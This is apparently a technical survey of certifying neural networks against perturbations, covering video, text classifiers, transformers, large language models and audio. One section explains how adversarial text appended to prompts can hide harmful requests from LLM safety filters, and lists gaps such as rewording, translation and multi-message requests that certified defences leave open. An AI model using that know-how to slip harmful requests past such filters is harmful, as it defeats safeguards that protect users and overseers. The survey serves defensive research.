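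A video clip of sixteen colour frames, each 112 × 112 pixels, contains 602,112 values, about 200 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Sasaki, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues extended NNV's star sets to video classifiers in 2025. A norm ball is an especially odd model of changes to video, since it lets every pixel change independently from frame to frame, while dirt on a lens stays where it is. A specification that links the changes across frames would be more realistic and have fewer unknowns.

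### Do generative models make specifications realistic?

Some realistic changes to a scene, such as wet snow on a windscreen, have no known short formula. A generative model, a network trained to produce images, can stand in for one. In the contest's distribution-shift benchmark, such a model passes its output to an MNIST classifier, and the two form one network. Of the combined network's 792 inputs, 784 are the pixels of a digit, which stay fixed. The other eight describe a change to the digit, in this case a slant, and vary within a ball. α,β-CROWN and five other verifiers settled all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples.

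This approach is attractive because a few numbers can describe a change that would otherwise take thousands of pixel values to specify, and the verifier doesn't have to model optics. Durand and colleagues call a related method, which verifies networks in the space of such numbers, very efficient. They also note that it modifies the network and ignores exact formulas where these exist. Slant, for example, has an exact geometric formula.

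However, the proof covers only generated images. If real snow looks different from anything the generator produces within the ball, the certificate does not apply to it. Counterexamples are also ambiguous. In the contest's cGAN benchmark, a generator produces an image of a car at a specified distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 specifications and refuted 12. A refutation may mean that the second network estimated the distance incorrectly or that the generator put the car in the wrong place. A benchmark for taxiing aircraft uses the same construction, so its counterexamples are ambiguous for the same reason.

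Camera formulas also rest on assumptions, such as a flat scene and a known lens. An engineer can check those with a ruler and a calibration chart, but a generator has to be tested against real data. One could take photographs of real snow that the generator never saw in training, search the ball for the closest generated image to each, and count how many come close. A small pixel ball around every generated image could cover the remaining difference. Generative models therefore still require an assumption, but one can measure how often it fails. Without such a count for a particular generator, certificates based on it are evidence only about synthetic snow.

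## How is a text classifier certified?

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing a label, such as "favourable" for a film review or "medical" for a question to a chatbot. Replacing words with synonyms can mislead a text classifier as badly as faint pixel changes mislead an image classifier. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, used dictionary synonyms to attack a convolutional network that labels 89.7% of IMDB film reviews correctly. After the attack, the network was still right on only 0.6% of the reviews it had labelled correctly before. Bound propagation, smoothing and Lipschitz bounds can all be applied to text, but each needs a perturbation set, and a sensible one is hard to define for text.

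### Why a norm ball does not suit text

A network for text first turns each word into an embedding of perhaps 300 numbers. A small norm ball around an embedding may contain no other word's embedding. A larger ball may include words with the opposite meaning, because words that appear in similar contexts, such as "hot" and "cold", tend to get similar embeddings.

A single word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give the example of "pain when straightening knee" becoming "no pain when straightening knee". But "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" means the same with or without "not". Whether a change is harmless depends on what the classifier is for, and no distance between embeddings captures that.

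Researchers therefore usually list the permitted replacements for each word. Bouri and colleagues, for instance, allow up to eight of the nearest words within a fixed distance. The perturbation set is then finite but very large. If each word in a 20-word sentence can stay as it is or be replaced by any of five synonyms, there are 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Testing them all at a million per second would take 116 years.

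The lists can be wrong too. Casadio and colleagues note that replacing "good" with "best" can change the correct answer on a dataset that asks whether one sentence implies another. A proof that the label stays the same would then certify a wrong answer.

### One box for every substitution

Two 2019 papers, by Jia and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, applied interval bounds to text. For each word, the verifier records the lowest and highest value of every coordinate across the embeddings of all permitted replacements, which gives one box per word. A single interval pass through the network then covers all 3.7 × 10¹⁵ sentences, so the work depends on the number of words, not the number of combinations.

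The price is looseness. Suppose embeddings have just two coordinates, a and b, and a network scores each word as 2a − b:

| Word | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| great | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| fine | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The lowest-scoring real choice is "fine", at 0.7. But the box also contains the point a = 0.5, b = 0.4, which matches no word and scores 0.6. If the network adds the scores of 20 such words, the true minimum is 14, but the interval bound is 12. Later layers widen the gap further, so both groups also trained their networks on interval bounds.

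Such training lowers accuracy, as it does for images. In the comparison by Bouri and colleagues, a convolutional network trained this way labels 81.7% of the IMDB reviews correctly, eight points fewer than the ordinary network. Under attack, it still labels about 76% correctly, compared with less than 3% for the ordinary network. The last two figures come from attacks, so they don't show how much a verifier could prove.

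The box does not work for typing errors, as Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. If an attacker may replace any one character with any other, the box has to allow every character at every position, so it contains every text of that length. No useful classifier gives all of those texts the same label. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by running the first layers separately on each altered text and drawing the box around the results, but this can take tens of thousands of runs for one text. Interval bounds still cannot handle inserted or deleted characters, because they need a fixed number of inputs.

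### Limiting what one edit can do

Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant instead. They measure the change to a text by Levenshtein distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. If a single edit can change the margin m by at most G, the Lipschitz constant, then the classifier withstands at least m/G edits, rounded down. With m = 2.6 and G = 1, the classifier is certified against two edits.

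G is the product of one factor per layer, as for images. The factor for the embedding layer is the larger of the length of the longest character embedding, which limits the effect of an insertion or deletion, and the greatest distance between two embeddings, which limits the effect of a replacement. Deeper layers output sequences of vectors, for which the Levenshtein distance has no meaning, so the proof uses a related distance that measures insertions and replacements in the same way.

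After training with G held at 1, they certified 38.80% of texts in AG-News, a collection of news stories, against one edit, and 13.93% against two. A certificate takes only one run of the network, which makes the method about 10,000 times as fast as earlier ones. For one edit, the main gain is speed, because a verifier could also test every possible edit. But 30,000 single edits form about 450 million pairs, which are impractical to test for each text. The percentages are still low for such small changes, since two typing errors in a news story would hardly bother a reader.

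In recent work, Bouri and colleagues report a much higher figure, a "certified robust accuracy" of up to 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics. This is accuracy under attack, not a proved share, and it was measured on 1,000 texts that the network had already classified correctly. Since the network classifies only 63.3% of all texts correctly, the figure corresponds to about 57% of all texts. The same conversion gives 49% for GBM, the best earlier method in the comparison, so the new method's lead shrinks from 23 points to 8.

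The theory behind the method has a problem as well. GBM computes a limit Mⱼ on how fast the output can change with each input j, anywhere in the permitted range. S-GBT adds a limit Tⱼₖ on how fast those rates themselves can change, and bounds the change in the output by

Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

But if Mⱼ holds everywhere, the first sum is already a valid bound, and the second can only loosen it. Penalising the T values in training may well produce networks that are harder to attack, but it cannot make this certificate tighter than the one from GBM's term alone.

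### Voting over reworded copies

SAFER, which Ye and colleagues published in 2020, adapts randomised smoothing to text. It replaces words in each copy of the text with random synonyms, instead of adding Gaussian noise, before taking the vote.

The certificate follows from comparing the copies of the original with the copies of the attacker's version. Suppose an attacker swaps one word for another, and the two words' synonym lists are equally long and 90% the same. One can then pair up the copies so that 90% of the pairs are identical, and the attack affects the vote only in the remaining 10%. If the attacker swaps r words, a share 0.9ʳ of the pairs is still identical. A label with a share p of the original vote therefore keeps its majority as long as

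p − (1 − 0.9ʳ) > 1/2.

With p = 0.98, this holds for up to six swapped words, and even a unanimous vote wouldn't extend it to seven. An interval box allows every word to change at once, if the network is small enough for the bounds to stay useful.

Random deletion handles a wider range of edits. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies a classifier against inserted, deleted and replaced words by using copies of the text with words deleted at random. An edited word can't influence a copy that lacks it, so the deletion rate replaces the 0.9 in the formula. Deleting 90% of the words again certifies six edits at p = 0.98, but leaves the classifier only about 20 words of a 200-word review. At a 50% rate, the formula certifies no edits, even if the vote is unanimous. *AdaptDel* lets the rate vary from text to text.

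Smoothing has certified much larger models than deterministic methods. In the survey by Casadio and colleagues, deterministic certificates cover networks of up to about a million parameters, while SAFER certified transformers of about a hundred million. SAFER used 5,000 reworded copies of each text, at 99% confidence. *CluCERT* (2025) applies substitution smoothing to large language models, with 1,000 reworded copies per input. Any errors in the synonym lists carry over into these guarantees.

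### Why attention is hard to bound

Most current language models are transformers, whose attention layers let each word draw on all the others. An attention layer computes three vectors for every word i, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, its output for word i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ).

The formula for the weights aᵢⱼ, called softmax, makes them positive and makes them add up to 1.

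In a ReLU network, every uncertain value is only ever multiplied by a fixed weight. Here uncertain values multiply each other, once in qᵢ·kⱼ and again in aᵢⱼvⱼ. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, enclose each product between two linear functions. If x lies between lₓ and uₓ, and y between l and u, then neither factor of (x − lₓ)(y − l) is negative. Multiplying out gives a lower bound, and (x − lₓ)(u − y) gives an upper bound in the same way:

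lx + lₓy − lₓl ≤ xy ≤ ux + lₓy − lₓu.

For x and y between 1 and 2, the bounds at the midpoint are 2 and 2.5, and the true product is 2.25. The largest gap between the two bounds is the width of x's range times the width of y's range. If both ranges double, the gap quadruples, and the next attention layer starts from these wider ranges.

Softmax adds a division, which Shi and colleagues treat as multiplication by 1/y. It also makes the weights add up to 1, a constraint that simple bounds ignore. For two words whose scores qᵢ·kⱼ each lie between −1 and 1, either weight can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88. If both values vⱼ equal 1, the output is exactly 1, but an interval verifier treats the weights as independent and gives an output range of 0.24 to 1.76.

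The amount of computation also grows, since every output depends on every word in the text. CROWN substitutes backwards from the output, so it has to keep track of all these dependencies. Shi and colleagues compute bounds forwards through the attention layers and backwards through the rest, which reduces the computation by a factor equal to the length of the text.

Their certificates give the largest norm ball around the embeddings of chosen words within which the label stays fixed, but that ball may not contain any other word. Better bounds would not fix this. Bonaert and colleagues (2021) used zonotopes to certify larger transformers, and aimed their method, DeepT, at synonym attacks. According to Casadio and colleagues, though, DeepT still describes word changes as balls around embeddings.

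Model size is the other limit. BERT-base, a 2018 transformer that is small by today's standards, has about 110 million parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as the transformers these proofs cover.

### Leaving the language model out of the proof

Casadio and colleagues, who designed the safeNLP benchmark, avoid this obstacle by verifying only the small classifier that labels a sentence's embedding, not the fixed language model that computes the embedding. The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, while their smallest embedding model has 22 million parameters.

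The team chose two tasks in which a chatbot's mistake could have legal or medical consequences. The R-U-A-Robot dataset contains 6,800 sentences, half of which ask, more or less clearly, whether the user is talking to a machine. The medical dataset contains 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 other questions, largely from Reddit. The classifier is meant to filter questions before they reach a chatbot. If it recognises a medical query or a question about whether the user is talking to a machine, the system gives a fixed, safe reply. Missing such a question is worse than flagging a harmless one, so the team verifies only regions around these critical sentences.

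To build a region, the team starts with one sentence and alters it in several ways. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", word-level changes include dropping "me", doubling "can" and changing "are" to "were". Other changes add typing errors, and the language models Polyjuice and Vicuna rephrase whole sentences. The embedding model turns the original and its variants into points. The team rotates the coordinate axes to follow the directions in which the sentences vary most, which makes the boxes smaller, and then draws the smallest box around the points. The specification requires everything inside that box to get the critical label.

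One could test the handful of sentences that define a box directly, without any verifier. The box is useful only if it also catches wordings that nobody has thought of. Casadio and colleagues therefore generated a large set of altered sentences and counted how many fell inside at least one region, a share they call generalisability. They compared the boxes with plain cubes, which extend by ε in every direction from a sentence's embedding:

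| Region around each sentence | Dataset | Proved, ordinary training | Proved, robust training | Altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | robot | 88.7% | 98.2% | 2.0% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | robot | 1.8% | 18.5% | 38.5% |
| Box around word changes | robot | 11.7% | 45.1% | 47.7% |
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | medical | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | medical | 38.0% | 62.6% | 28.5% |
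| Box around rephrasings | medical | 61.6% | 82.2% | 28.7% |

(The proofs come from Marabou, a complete verifier descended from Reluplex, except those for the smallest cubes, which come from the incomplete verifier ERAN. The last column counts all regions, proved or not.)

A high proved share can be misleading on its own. The smallest cubes have a proved share of 99.6%, but they contain only 10 of 11,209 altered medical queries. At ε = 0.05 the cubes contain many more sentences, but the proved share is much lower. The boxes do better on both measures, presumably because they extend only in directions in which real rewordings move the embedding.

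Robust training here means adversarial training inside the regions, and it lowers ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point on each dataset. Adding the altered sentences to the training data did not bring the same benefit, and on the medical boxes it made verification harder. The proved share also depends on the verifier. On the boxes in the last row, α,β-CROWN raised it from 82.2% to 88.4%, while ERAN proved 57.4%.

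The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP uses boxes of this kind. Its classifiers were trained to be robust on the same sort of boxes, according to Ladner and colleagues, so its results do not apply to a text classifier with ordinary training.

### What a proved box contains

A person cannot tell which sentences a box covers by inspecting it, because the embedding model turns sentences into points but cannot be run backwards, and most points in a box correspond to no sentence. The word-change boxes fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume that the training sentences span, yet they contain nearly half of the altered sentences. This result is encouraging, but it overstates how well the method works, because the test sentences are alterations of the same originals that define the boxes, and some use the same kinds of alteration.

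A later experiment shows this bias. Casadio and colleagues drew new boxes around typing errors, word changes and Vicuna's rephrasings together, and this time counted only the altered sentences inside proved boxes. In the best case for each dataset, they proved 73.5% of the medical boxes, which held 70.6% of the altered medical queries, and 21.9% of the robot boxes, which held 21.7% of the altered robot questions. One would expect such a close match if each box mainly catches the sentences used to draw it. Questions from people who had never seen the dataset would make a fairer test.

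A proved box may also contain sentences that mean something else. The team measures this with the embedding error, which is the share of boxes that contain at least one altered sentence from the opposite class. In the same experiment, it found no such boxes in the medical dataset and 3 among the 3,400 robot boxes. Only about 740 of those 3,400 boxes had a proof, so the error rate among proved boxes is closer to 0.4% than to the paper's 0.09%. One of the opposite-class sentences was "You a chump", altered from "Are you a chump?".

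The measure doesn't capture a more common error, in which Vicuna's rephrasing of a critical sentence is no longer critical. For example, Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask about the chatbot's identity. Two annotators checked 50 of its rephrasings from the robot dataset and judged that 20% and 24% no longer deserved the label, although they often disagreed about which ones. Such sentences enlarge the boxes and then count as successes for generalisability, not as embedding errors. Discarding rephrasings whose embeddings lay far from the original raised the proved share of robot boxes from 15.9% to 21.9%, but this filter relies on the same embedding model whose reliability is in doubt.

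For a filter that should err on the side of caution, an innocent question that falls inside a proved box does little harm, since the user merely gets a standard reply. Critical questions that fall outside every proved box are a greater danger, because the classifier may still recognise them but is not proved to. Once a question has arrived, a box adds little, since the small classifier can label the question almost instantly. The box is useful as a guarantee made in advance, but that guarantee covers a set of points rather than a list of wordings that a lawyer or a doctor could check.

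## Can anything be certified about large language models?

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. A text classifier has only a few possible labels, whereas an LLM has a vast number of possible replies and often no single correct one. Researchers have still published "certificates" for LLMs, and they use the word for three different claims:

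- a proof about the network's own computation, such as that its next token stays the same throughout a perturbation set
- a proof about a filter around the model, such as that it still catches a harmful request after an attacker adds text
- a statistical bound on how often the model misbehaves on prompts drawn at random from a stated distribution.

The statistical bound is not a certificate in this report's sense, because it allows failures on some prompts as long as they are rare.

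### Proving that the next token stays the same

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed bounds through all of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They know of no earlier verification of a language model's output at this size. They took 50 inputs and let every number in every token's embedding change by up to 0.002. For 45 inputs, the bounds guaranteed that the most likely next token stayed ahead of the next 19 candidates. A search found counterexamples for the other five, so the bounds could hardly be tighter on this limited question. Against the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they could certify only 20 inputs, because they used a cruder Lipschitz bound for the remaining tokens.

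The method uses zonotopes that also allow products of the shared variables, which suits the multiplications in attention. It also keeps the constraint that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Based on these ranges alone, the first and second could both be 0.5. But the weights must add up to 1, and the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, so the second cannot exceed 0.3. The first is therefore always at least 0.2 larger than the second.

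The next-token results are not strict proofs, although Zhang and colleagues call all their results sound. Beyond the first layer, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation around the input and adds an allowance for the error. A formula gives a proven allowance, but on a small test network this was at least 75 times as large as an estimate from samples. For GPT-2's output, they therefore used an estimate from samples, doubled for safety. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials, which supports the results but does not prove them.

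The perturbation set is also tiny. Its radius is about 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so it contains no real text except the original. The specification is often false for real word changes. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that replacing one word with a dictionary synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases. Many of those changes may be harmless, since a sentence can continue well in more than one way.

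### Why bounds get worse with depth and length

Zhang and colleagues also tested a property inside the network, namely whether an attention "head" keeps giving its largest weight to the same token. An attention layer contains several heads, and each computes its own attention weights.

| Model and layer | Radius | Certified | Certified by CROWN | Unbroken by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 72.7% |
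| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% |

In GPT-2 small, the gap between the certified share and the share that attacks failed to break grew from 2.5 percentage points in the first layer to 30.2 in the second of its twelve layers. Certification took about 45 minutes per input on GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), even at half the radius.

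As in transformer text classifiers, the error from multiplying uncertain values builds up from one attention layer to the next. Representing the values as polynomials avoids some of this error, but the product of two 100-term polynomials can have 10,000 terms, and the next layer multiplies again. A verifier has to replace most of the terms with intervals, which lose track of how the values depend on each other. The linear approximation avoids this growth, but at the second layer of GPT-2 small it tracked only 128 of the 6,144 input directions (eight tokens with 768 numbers each). Tighter bounds would help, and Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that the advantage of theirs increases with depth.

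Ladner and Althoff propose to verify each block of layers separately. If the box of possible outputs from each block fits inside the box of inputs verified for the next, the proofs combine into one for the whole model. The boxes don't fit yet, and at the sixth layer of GPT-2 the verified box is about five times too small. So far, they have verified how closely a simpler, more readable network imitates single layers of the model, over sets built from sampled inputs. Researchers use such stand-ins to interpret what a model computes. For one sentence, only two or three of the stand-in's 20 most active features are proven to remain among the top 20 when the wording changes.

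Generated text is harder to certify. Suppose the model always picks the most likely token. If a verifier proves that the first token of the reply is the same for every input in the perturbation set, that token adds no new uncertainty. Otherwise, the verifier has to follow every possible first token. With just two possibilities at each step, a 100-token reply has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. Even if proofs succeeded independently at 90% of steps, they would cover a whole 100-token reply only about once in 38,000 attempts.

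A verifier can fail on long inputs even when the network is stable. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes an experiment on a small recurrent network that predicts text one character at a time. A method that carried its approximation errors as intervals certified nothing once the altered character was 128 or more places back. A more careful zonotope method still certified a small radius at 1,024 places, but took 135 seconds instead of 3. Yet in a first run, attacks that altered a character just eight places back could not change the prediction. There were only six samples, but they suggest that errors in the bounds can keep accumulating after a character has stopped having any real influence on the prediction.

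Another approach is to replace the transformer with something easier to analyse. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2024) uses the equivalence in its title to verify robustness to edits that change a text's length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) then approximates the recurrent network with a finite-state machine with weighted transitions. Its guarantees so far apply to a restricted transformer architecture.

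### Every possible reply to one prompt

Certifying larger models becomes feasible if the specification covers only one prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's reply passes a given check, taking into account every reply the model could produce. This certificate covers one input and all its possible outputs, unlike a robustness certificate, which covers many inputs and one required output.

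The verifier builds a tree of partial replies. At each step it runs the model once on the most likely unfinished reply, which gives the probability of every possible next token. When a reply is complete, the verifier applies the check. Suppose the finished replies that pass have a total probability of 0.70, those that fail 0.05, and the unfinished ones the remaining 0.25. The probability of passing then lies between 0.70 and 0.95. These bounds are sound whenever the verifier stops, and they don't require any bounds on attention, because the verifier only runs the model on exact text.

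If the user requires a 99% chance of passing, this prompt is already provably risky, since its chance is at most 95%. Proving a prompt safe is much harder, because the verifier would have to find passing replies with a total probability of at least 99%, and each long reply has a very small probability. For example, if every token in the most likely 100-token reply has a probability of 90%, the whole reply has a probability of less than 0.003%.

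Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. Their verifier proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sound sampling method did with the same budget, and it needed fewer runs of the model. The probabilities apply to the model's standard sampling setting, so other settings need a new calculation. For reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, the verifier samples a chain and bounds the answers that could follow it. That bound does not cover other chains the model might have written.

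*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) reduces the work of checking by considering only the most likely tokens at each step. If those tokens hold 99% of the probability at every step, the 100-token outputs built from them hold only about 37% of the total probability. The result is still valid for a system that restricts its tokens in the same way when generating text, but for an unrestricted system it leaves most replies unexamined.

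### Filters with a guarantee

An attacker may hide a harmful request from a safety filter by adding text to it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced a defence called erase-and-check, which runs the filter on the prompt and on copies with some tokens removed. It treats the prompt as harmful if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added no more tokens than the method removes, one of the copies is the original request, so the method is guaranteed to catch any harmful request that the filter flags without the added text. Certified accuracy on harmful requests is therefore at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on them.

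The cost depends on where the attacker may add text. For a prompt of 100 tokens, of which up to 20 may be the attacker's, the worst-case number of filter runs is:

| Position of the added tokens | Filter runs |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

More runs also mean more false alarms. If its errors were independent, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would block 19% of harmless prompts after 21 runs. The errors are correlated because the copies resemble one another, but the 2023 paper still found that accuracy on safe prompts fell as the method erased more tokens, especially with Llama 2 as the filter. A classifier trained to recognise harmful prompts reduced both the false alarms and the slowness. The random-deletion votes used for text classifiers do not need more copies as the number of edits grows, but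 they work only if the request is still recognisable after many deletions.

The guarantee does not cover requests that the filter misses in their plain form, rewording, translation, requests spread over several messages, or additions longer than the limit. These gaps matter more than the cost because an attacker can choose a disguise that the guarantee does not cover.

One could instead try to prove that a filter catches a whole region of harmful meanings. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) attempts this for filters built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. It leaves the language model out of the proof, as safeNLP does, and verifies only the final step, which computes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. If coordinate i lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, has weight wᵢ, and b is a constant, the lowest possible sum is exactly

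Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

Every box tested contained points that the filter would let through, but, as with safeNLP's boxes, such points need not correspond to any real text. Suppose two harmful prompts have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the filter flags a prompt when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is positive. It flags both prompts, but the smallest box around them also contains (0, 0), which it would not flag.

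### Failure rates over a distribution of prompts

Sampling works on a model of any size, including one that is available only through a company's interface. An evaluator states a distribution of prompts, draws n of them independently and counts the failures. If there are none, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Testing 300 prompts without a failure bounds the failure rate at about 1%, and testing 3,000 bounds it at about 0.1%. Even at the lower bound, a service that answers a million such prompts a day could still fail about a thousand times a day.

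The distribution can be elaborate. *Lumos* (2025) presents a programming language for writing the distribution as a graph. A program then assembles random prompts from the graph. A graph of rivers, cities and countries, for example, could generate questions that test factual knowledge. To test for bias, one could draw a question at random, ask it about two groups of people and compare the answers. Wadhwa and colleagues list statistical work from 2024 and 2025 on knowledge, bias, conversations over several turns and agents' choice of tools.

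They also combined sampling with their own proofs. They drew system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) from a distribution designed to provoke harmful replies, and bounded the model's replies to each one. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of that distribution was risky for every model and task they tested. The confidence level covers only the choice of prompts, because the bounds for each prompt are deterministic. The 42% figure does not apply to ordinary conversations, because the prompts were deliberately hostile.

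Someone or something must also decide what counts as a failure, and for large samples this is usually another model, which makes mistakes. If a judge catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, a true rate of 5% will look like 5.9%. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (observed rate − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02).

Those error rates come from examples that people labelled. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops statistical tests for use with imperfect judges. It warns that any bias in the labels carries over into the certificate, and that statistical validity does not guarantee moral correctness.

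A change in the prompts can invalidate the bound even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model fails on half of all prompts of one type and never on others. If that type makes up 1% of the test distribution, the failure rate is 0.5%. If it later makes up 20% of what users ask, the rate is 10%. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) states that a new generator, new sampling settings or a new prompt distribution requires recomputing the bound. The test distribution may include attacks, but an attacker who studies the model will look for prompts that were rare in that distribution. Recomputing takes one pass over new examples, but people have to label them first, which is probably the larger expense.

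### What would be worth proving about open-ended text?

*Lumos* takes the optimistic view that developers can write useful specifications as programs. It includes specifications for privacy and for models that interpret driving scenes, and reports that current LLMs can write correct specifications without being shown examples. This makes specifications easy to produce, but it doesn't show that the prompts resemble real use or that the check captures what people care about.

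Wadhwa and colleagues are more cautious. They write that properties such as harmfulness have "no complete formal specification", and that no program can decide in general whether code is secure. Their verifier therefore needs a fixed program, called an oracle, that passes or fails each reply. The oracle may look for a certain string, analyse code or be a trained classifier. The proof covers only whether replies pass the oracle, so a toxic reply that the classifier misses counts as safe.

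*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) is more doubtful still. It argues that checking partial output helps with code, database queries and structured data, where a program can catch an error before it affects later text. The quality of a story depends on the whole text, so it cannot be assessed by checking the first half. This is a good argument against checks during generation. It does not rule out checking the finished text, as Wadhwa and colleagues do, but nobody can write such a check for a story.

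The most convincing specifications are for output that already has exact rules. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Stathatos and colleagues, 2026) analyses models that write plans as sequences of operations, or molecules as strings of symbols. It represents generation as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. The analysis can predict how often random sampling plus a checker will find a correct plan when the model's most likely output is wrong. *AGDecode* (2026) uses a logic solver to check program code as the model writes it. Checking every token can be too slow, so the system may accept tokens provisionally and go back if a later check fails.

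If a program can check a reply, an operator can run it on every reply and block the failures, which is a stronger safeguard than a proven bound on the failure rate. Wadhwa and colleagues answer that this does not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the check. But anyone who has the weights can also retrain them, and the proof applies only to the original weights. Such bounds are therefore more useful for helping a company choose a model to build on, since it can recompute them for its own prompts, than for protecting against a determined attacker.

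## What can be certified about speech and audio models?

A waveform is a list of air pressure measurements from a microphone, commonly 16,000 per second for speech. Most audio networks classify features computed from the waveform by a front end. The front end cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and measures how much energy each window contains at each frequency. It then adds up the energy within a few dozen frequency bands, spaced roughly to match human hearing, and takes the logarithm of each total. With 64 bands and a new window every hundredth of a second, one second of sound becomes about 6,400 numbers, called log-mel features.

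A perturbation set can therefore contain altered waveforms or altered features, and neither kind converts easily into the other. Doubling the amplitude of a recording quadruples the energy in every band, which adds ln 4, or 1.39, to each of the 6,400 features. That is an L2 change of 111, although a listener hears the same words, only louder. A hiss too faint to hear can raise the energy of a silent band a hundredfold and leave a loud band almost unchanged.

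### Three places to add noise

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies, certifies changes to whatever the noise was added to. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, compare three options: noise on the waveform, noise on the log-mel features, and noise on the waveform followed by another processing step such as clipping. They tested convolutional networks on two collections of recordings. Speech Commands has one-second clips of single words, here in 12 classes, and ESC-50 has five-second clips of environmental sounds in 50 classes. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies and a confidence of 99.9%. With noise on the waveform, the results at the lowest and highest noise levels were:

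| Dataset | Noise σ | Certified | Median radius | Disturbance below signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands | 0.0025 | 92.25% | 0.0080 | 84.0 dB |
| Speech Commands | 0.02 | 92.10% | 0.0640 | 65.9 dB |
| ESC-50 | 0.0025 | 68.70% | 0.0080 | 91.0 dB |
| ESC-50 | 0.02 | 65.53% | 0.0640 | 72.9 dB |

The "certified" column counts every clip that the vote classifies correctly with a radius above zero, so it is not the certified accuracy at the median radius.

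The median radius is the same for both datasets because it is the largest value the method could return. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower confidence bound on that label's probability is 0.001^(1/10,000), or 0.99931. The radius is then σ·Φ⁻¹(0.99931), about 3.2σ, which is 0.0080 for σ = 0.0025. The median equals this maximum at every noise level tested, so at least half of the radii come from unanimous votes and are limited by the number of samples rather than by the networks. On Speech Commands, an eightfold increase in noise hardly changed the certified share, so still more noise would probably have given larger radii with little drop in that share.

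The last column compares the L2 size of the whole signal with the radius, in decibels (dB), where every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude. Park and colleagues attribute the 7 dB gap between the datasets to different waveform energies. The energies differ because the clips differ in length. The published figures are consistent with recordings scaled to an average level (root mean square) of 1, so a one-second clip has an L2 size of √16,000, or 126, and a five-second clip has √80,000, or 283. The ratio is √5, which is 7 dB. The ESC-50 certificates have the same radius per clip, spread over five times as many numbers.

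### How faint is 84 dB below the signal?

A disturbance 84 dB below the signal has about 1/15,800 of its amplitude. Ordinary conversation is roughly 60 dB above the threshold of hearing, so a disturbance 84 dB below it would be far too faint for anyone to hear. Saving the recording as a 16-bit file may add an error larger than the certified disturbance. If the average level of the speech is a tenth of the maximum the file can hold, rounding adds an error about 81 dB below the speech.

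Real attacks are much louder. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) made an undefended transcription network output sentences of their choice by adding disturbances averaging 27 dB below the speech. They estimate that disturbances stop being easily audible at around 20 to 25 dB below the speech.

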